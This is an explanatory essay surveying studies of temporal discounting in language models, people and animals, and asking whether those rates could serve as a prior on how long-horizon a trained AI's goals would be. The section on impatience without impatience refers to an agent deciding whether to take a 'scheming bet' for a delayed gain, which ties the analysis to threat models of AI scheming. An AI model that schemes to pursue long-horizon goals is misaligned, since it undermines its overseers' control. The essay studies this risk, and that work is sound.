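*EconEvals* (2025) tested how 16 models chose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers asked each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options in half of the repetitions, and found the constant annual interest rate that best fit each model's answers. The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a median of 5.7%.

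The answers were fairly consistent. On a reliability scale where random choices score 0.5 and perfect agreement with one rate scores 1, 15 of the 16 models scored at least 0.80. Giving the user one of 36 different names made almost no difference in the six models tested this way. However, changing a name is a mild change of wording, so we can't infer from this what a model would do if the reward weren't money or the choice weren't for someone else.

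These numbers look like ordinary interest rates and may just be that. Anyone who can invest $100 at 6% should prefer $100 now to $105 in a year, however patient they are. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month, its stated reasons included unforeseen expenses, the risk that the payer would default, and the trouble of waiting for an extra $5. The researchers also told the models which interest rate the user wanted, from 1% to 20%, and every model in this test followed the instruction at least 94% of the time on average. A model that can apply any of these rates on request may be using an estimate of what a typical user wants when nobody specifies a rate.

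The results also leave the shape of the discount curve uncertain. GPT-5's implied rate is 5.4% a year for a delay of one month and 4.9% for five years. A constant rate fits this about as well as a hyperbola, because the two barely differ over five years at such low rates. But if both start at 5.4% a year, a sum 100 years away keeps 16% of its weight under the hyperbola and 0.5% under the constant rate.

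GPT-4o's rate falls from 12.7% at one month to 6.4% at six months, which is much too fast for a hyperbola. A hyperbola that started at 12.7% would still be at about 12% after six months. *EconEvals* suggests that a fixed cost of having to wait at all explains high one-month rates, and this fits GPT-4o's rates better. A 56-cent cost added to a constant 6% rate would give 12.7% at one month and about 7% at six months.

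### The same models under different questions

Psychologists often measure impatience with the Kirby questionnaire, which has 27 choices between money today and more money later. A typical item offers $80 today or $85 in 157 days. Someone indifferent between the two has a hyperbolic discount parameter k of about 0.0004 per day, since 80 × (1 + 157k) = 85.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave this questionnaire to four models. They estimated k at 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for each of Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude, compared with 0.013 for a human control group. By this measure, the models are five to eight times as patient as people. But a k of 0.0016 per day is an initial discount rate of about 58% a year, which is 5 to 12 times the rates that *EconEvals* found for various Claude and Gemini models.

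Rios-Sialer and colleagues then varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the two Qwen3 models switched between the immediate and later sums. The median k rose to 0.018 for Qwen3-4B and 0.057 for Qwen3-8B, and the larger model changed its choice on only 8 of the 27 questions. When they asked Qwen3-4B to reason before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. When they asked Qwen3-8B to play a heroin patient, it chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately, explaining that waiting might help with impulse control.

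Instructions can shift a model's apparent patience too. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models a list of choices between 20 cents in four weeks and a smaller or equal sum sooner, and inferred a discount factor from the point where each model switched. The possible values ran from 0.62 to 0.95. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini covered nearly this whole range when told to be present-oriented and then future-oriented. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, and GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

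Some models' choices don't fit any discount curve. An agent that discounts should be more willing to wait when the later reward is relatively larger or the delay is shorter. Most of the models tested in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) didn't show this pattern. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later sum every time when it was listed second, but only 23% of the time when it was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7 chose it more than 90% of the time in either order.

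Studies also disagree about whether models are more or less patient than people:

- *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) estimated a discount rate for GPT of roughly 170% to 220% a year, depending on the language of the question. At those rates, a dollar a year away is worth 31 to 37 cents.
- *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do, over delays from one month to 50 years.
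- *Artificial Finance* (2025) placed seven models among the most patient of 53 countries. For four of them, the estimated yearly discount factor was above 1, which would mean that they valued later money more than the same amount now.

Newer models seem more patient, but the studies used different questions, so we can't tell how much of the change comes from the models.

### How discount rates vary between people

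The human control group has a k of 0.013 per day, so it values money delayed by 77 days at half as much as immediate money. The heroin patients in the same comparison have a k of 0.025 per day, so the same drop in value takes a delay of only 40 days. These are group figures, but a prior would need to reflect the whole distribution across individuals.

Psychologists commonly analyse the logarithm of k, because a few very impatient people can dominate an average of k itself. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) offers indirect support for this practice. It compared the Kirby questionnaire with another measure of willingness to wait among people in the United States and Japan. That measure correlated more strongly with the proportion of later rewards people chose on the questionnaire (0.57) than with k (−0.34). The proportion works much like a logarithmic score,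 because the questionnaire's items are spaced roughly evenly in the logarithm of k.

This suggests that the logarithm is a better scale, but it doesn't show that the logarithm of k follows a normal distribution. A proportion also limits the influence of extreme answers, and that alone could raise the correlation.

The 16 rates in *EconEvals* show a similar pattern. Their skewness (a measure of asymmetry that is zero for a normal distribution) is about 1.2, and the skewness of their logarithms is about 0.5. This is weak evidence, because most of the difference comes from two models with rates above 11%.

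Even if the logarithm of human discount rates were normally distributed, the share of long-horizon goals would depend on the spread and on the length of the episode. Suppose the median person values money half as much when it is delayed by 77 days, and the standard deviation is a factor of ten. Then 97% of people would have a half-value delay longer than a day, and 5% would have one longer than ten years. If the standard deviation were half as large on the logarithmic scale, only 0.04% would have one longer than ten years. A prior based on people could therefore make nearly all goals long-horizon for a one-day episode and almost none for a ten-year episode.

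### Discounting in animals

The choice of task can matter even more for animals. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) describes experiments by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys chose between rewards on a computer screen. The monkeys behaved as if they discounted by 10% per second in an abstract task, but they hardly discounted at all in a foraging task with the same timing. Blanchard and Hayden concluded that the monkeys had trouble understanding the abstract task.

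Neuroscientists can also look for discounting in the brain, where dopamine is thought to signal errors in predicted reward. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports dopamine signals from three parts of the rat striatum, a brain region involved in learning from rewards. The signals reflected long time horizons in the ventral part, shorter ones in the dorsomedial part and the shortest in the dorsolateral part. A rat therefore has no single discount factor that we could count as one observation. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, simulated an agent built from many parts, each with its own discount factor, and found that the agent as a whole discounted hyperbolically.

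A discount factor in the brain may also belong to a learning process rather than a goal. Temporal-difference learning corrects its estimates of future reward by comparing each one with γ times the next. If the estimate stays at 10 and no reward arrives, the error at every step is −1 when γ is 0.9 and zero when γ is 1. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports the response of dopamine neurons when neurons that carry such estimates were stimulated. During long stimulation, the response settled below its normal level, which implies a γ below 1. As with the γ in a training algorithm, we can't infer from this value how much the animal cares about next week.

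### The measurements on one scale

The table gives each fitted rate as the delay that halves a reward's value, which is 1/k for hyperbolic discounting and (ln 2)/ρ for discounting at a constant rate.

| Learner | Task | Fitted rate | Delay that halves value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 language models | $100 now or more later, for a user | 3.8% to 11.4% a year | 6 to 18 years | *EconEvals* |
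| Qwen3, Gemini, Claude | Kirby questionnaire | k = 0.0016 to 0.0025 per day | 400 to 625 days | Rios-Sialer and colleagues |
| GPT, 2023 | sooner or later payment | about 170% to 220% a year | 7 to 8 months | *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* |
| Human control group | Kirby questionnaire | k = 0.013 per day | 77 days | Rios-Sialer and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | varying the later sum | median k = 0.018 per day | 56 days | Rios-Sialer and colleagues |
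| Qwen3-8B | varying the later sum | median k = 0.057 per day | 18 days | Rios-Sialer and colleagues |
| Monkeys | abstract choice on a screen | 10% per second | 7 seconds | Gabaix and Laibson |

The delays span nearly eight orders of magnitude, so only a logarithmic scale can show them all clearly. But the spread comes largely from differences between tasks and species, so we can't use it to estimate how often repeated training runs would produce each discount rate.

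If we treated these rates as the discount rates of goals, the long-horizon share would depend on which row we used. The least patient model in *EconEvals* discounts at 11.4% a year, which corresponds to a horizon of almost nine years, so all 16 models would have long-horizon goals even for a six-month training episode. But a model that prefers $31 today to $620 in a week has a horizon of at most 2.3 days if it discounts at a constant rate, so its goal would not be long-horizon for a one-month episode.

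### Impatient behaviour without impatience

Gabaix and Laibson show that an agent that doesn't discount at all can look impatient because it has trouble predicting the future. Before their agent thinks about a particular outcome, it expects a value of μ, the average for outcomes of that kind, with variance σ_u². It then imagines the outcome and gets an estimate s that is right on average but noisy. The variance of the noise is σ_ε²t, which grows in proportion to the delay t.

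A rational agent combines the estimate with its prior expectation and relies less on the estimate the noisier it is. Its final expectation is

μ + D(t)(s − μ), where D(t) = σ_u²/(σ_u² + σ_ε²t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α = σ_ε²/σ_u².

If μ is zero, the agent values an outcome, on average, at its true value times D(t), which is exactly hyperbolic discounting with κ = α.

With α = 0.1 and μ = 0, this agent, like the hyperbolic agent with κ = 0.1, typically refuses the earlier scheming bet, even though the gain is really worth 100 units to it. If its forecasts improve and α falls to 0.05, it values the gain at 1.96 units on average and typically accepts, although its goal has an unlimited horizon in both cases.

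An experimenter could sometimes tell the two kinds of impatience apart, because discounting shrinks the value of a later outcome towards zero, while poor forecasting moves it towards the average, μ. If μ is 1 and α is again 0.1, D(t) is one half at ten steps, so the delay makes an agent that forecasts poorly value an outcome worth 0.5 at 0.75. A true discounter would value it at less than 0.5. Gabaix and Laibson also predict that their agent will become more patient as it gains experience with a type of choice or has more time to think. Unlike someone who knows they lack self-control, it does not want to restrict its later choices.

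Forecasting errors may not explain language models' answers. The questions state the amounts and dates, so the models have little to forecast except what the money will be worth and whether it will arrive. Reasoning before answering also made Qwen3-4B less willing to wait, the opposite of what the theory predicts. But forecasting errors could matter a great deal when a model acts over a long period and has to work out the consequences itself.

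### What the choices reveal about a model's goal

A model's answer to a question about money may not express something it wants. The models in these experiments generally didn't receive money, and they learned from human writing that contains many opinions about saving and waiting. For example, heroin patients in the human data were less willing to wait than the control group, but when Qwen3-8B answered as a heroin patient, it reasoned like someone committed to recovery. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that the model drew on accounts of addiction recovery in its training data.

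The reasons a model gives don't reliably match its choices. In one answer, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose $280 in 19 days. It also gave nearly identical reasons for choosing $47 today over $924 later and for choosing $925 later over $47 today.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found patterns of activity inside a version of Qwen3-4B that distinguish short-term from long-term preferences, and they could change the model's choices by adding such a pattern while it ran. The strongest intervention they report multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. This shows that something inside the model affects the preference it expresses, which choices alone can't establish. But the experiment looked only at answers to individual prompts, so it didn't test whether the model has a goal that persists from one task to the next, or how far into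 the future such a goal would reach.

Measuring that would require something like the gold-coin trade, with real consequences for whatever the model is pursuing. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues come closer to this than questions about money do, but they used much simpler agents.

Even good measurements of today's models might be weak evidence about future ones. The 16 models in *EconEvals* come from four companies, which may use similar data and methods, so they are far from 16 independent draws from a prior. They also learned to give helpful advice, and training a system to run a company for a year would select for something quite different. Human and animal patience evolved under pressures such as hunger, competition and a limited lifespan, which have no close equivalent in training. These observations show that very different discount rates are possible, but before using the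 rates from one of these cases as a prior, we would need a reason to think that future training resembles it.
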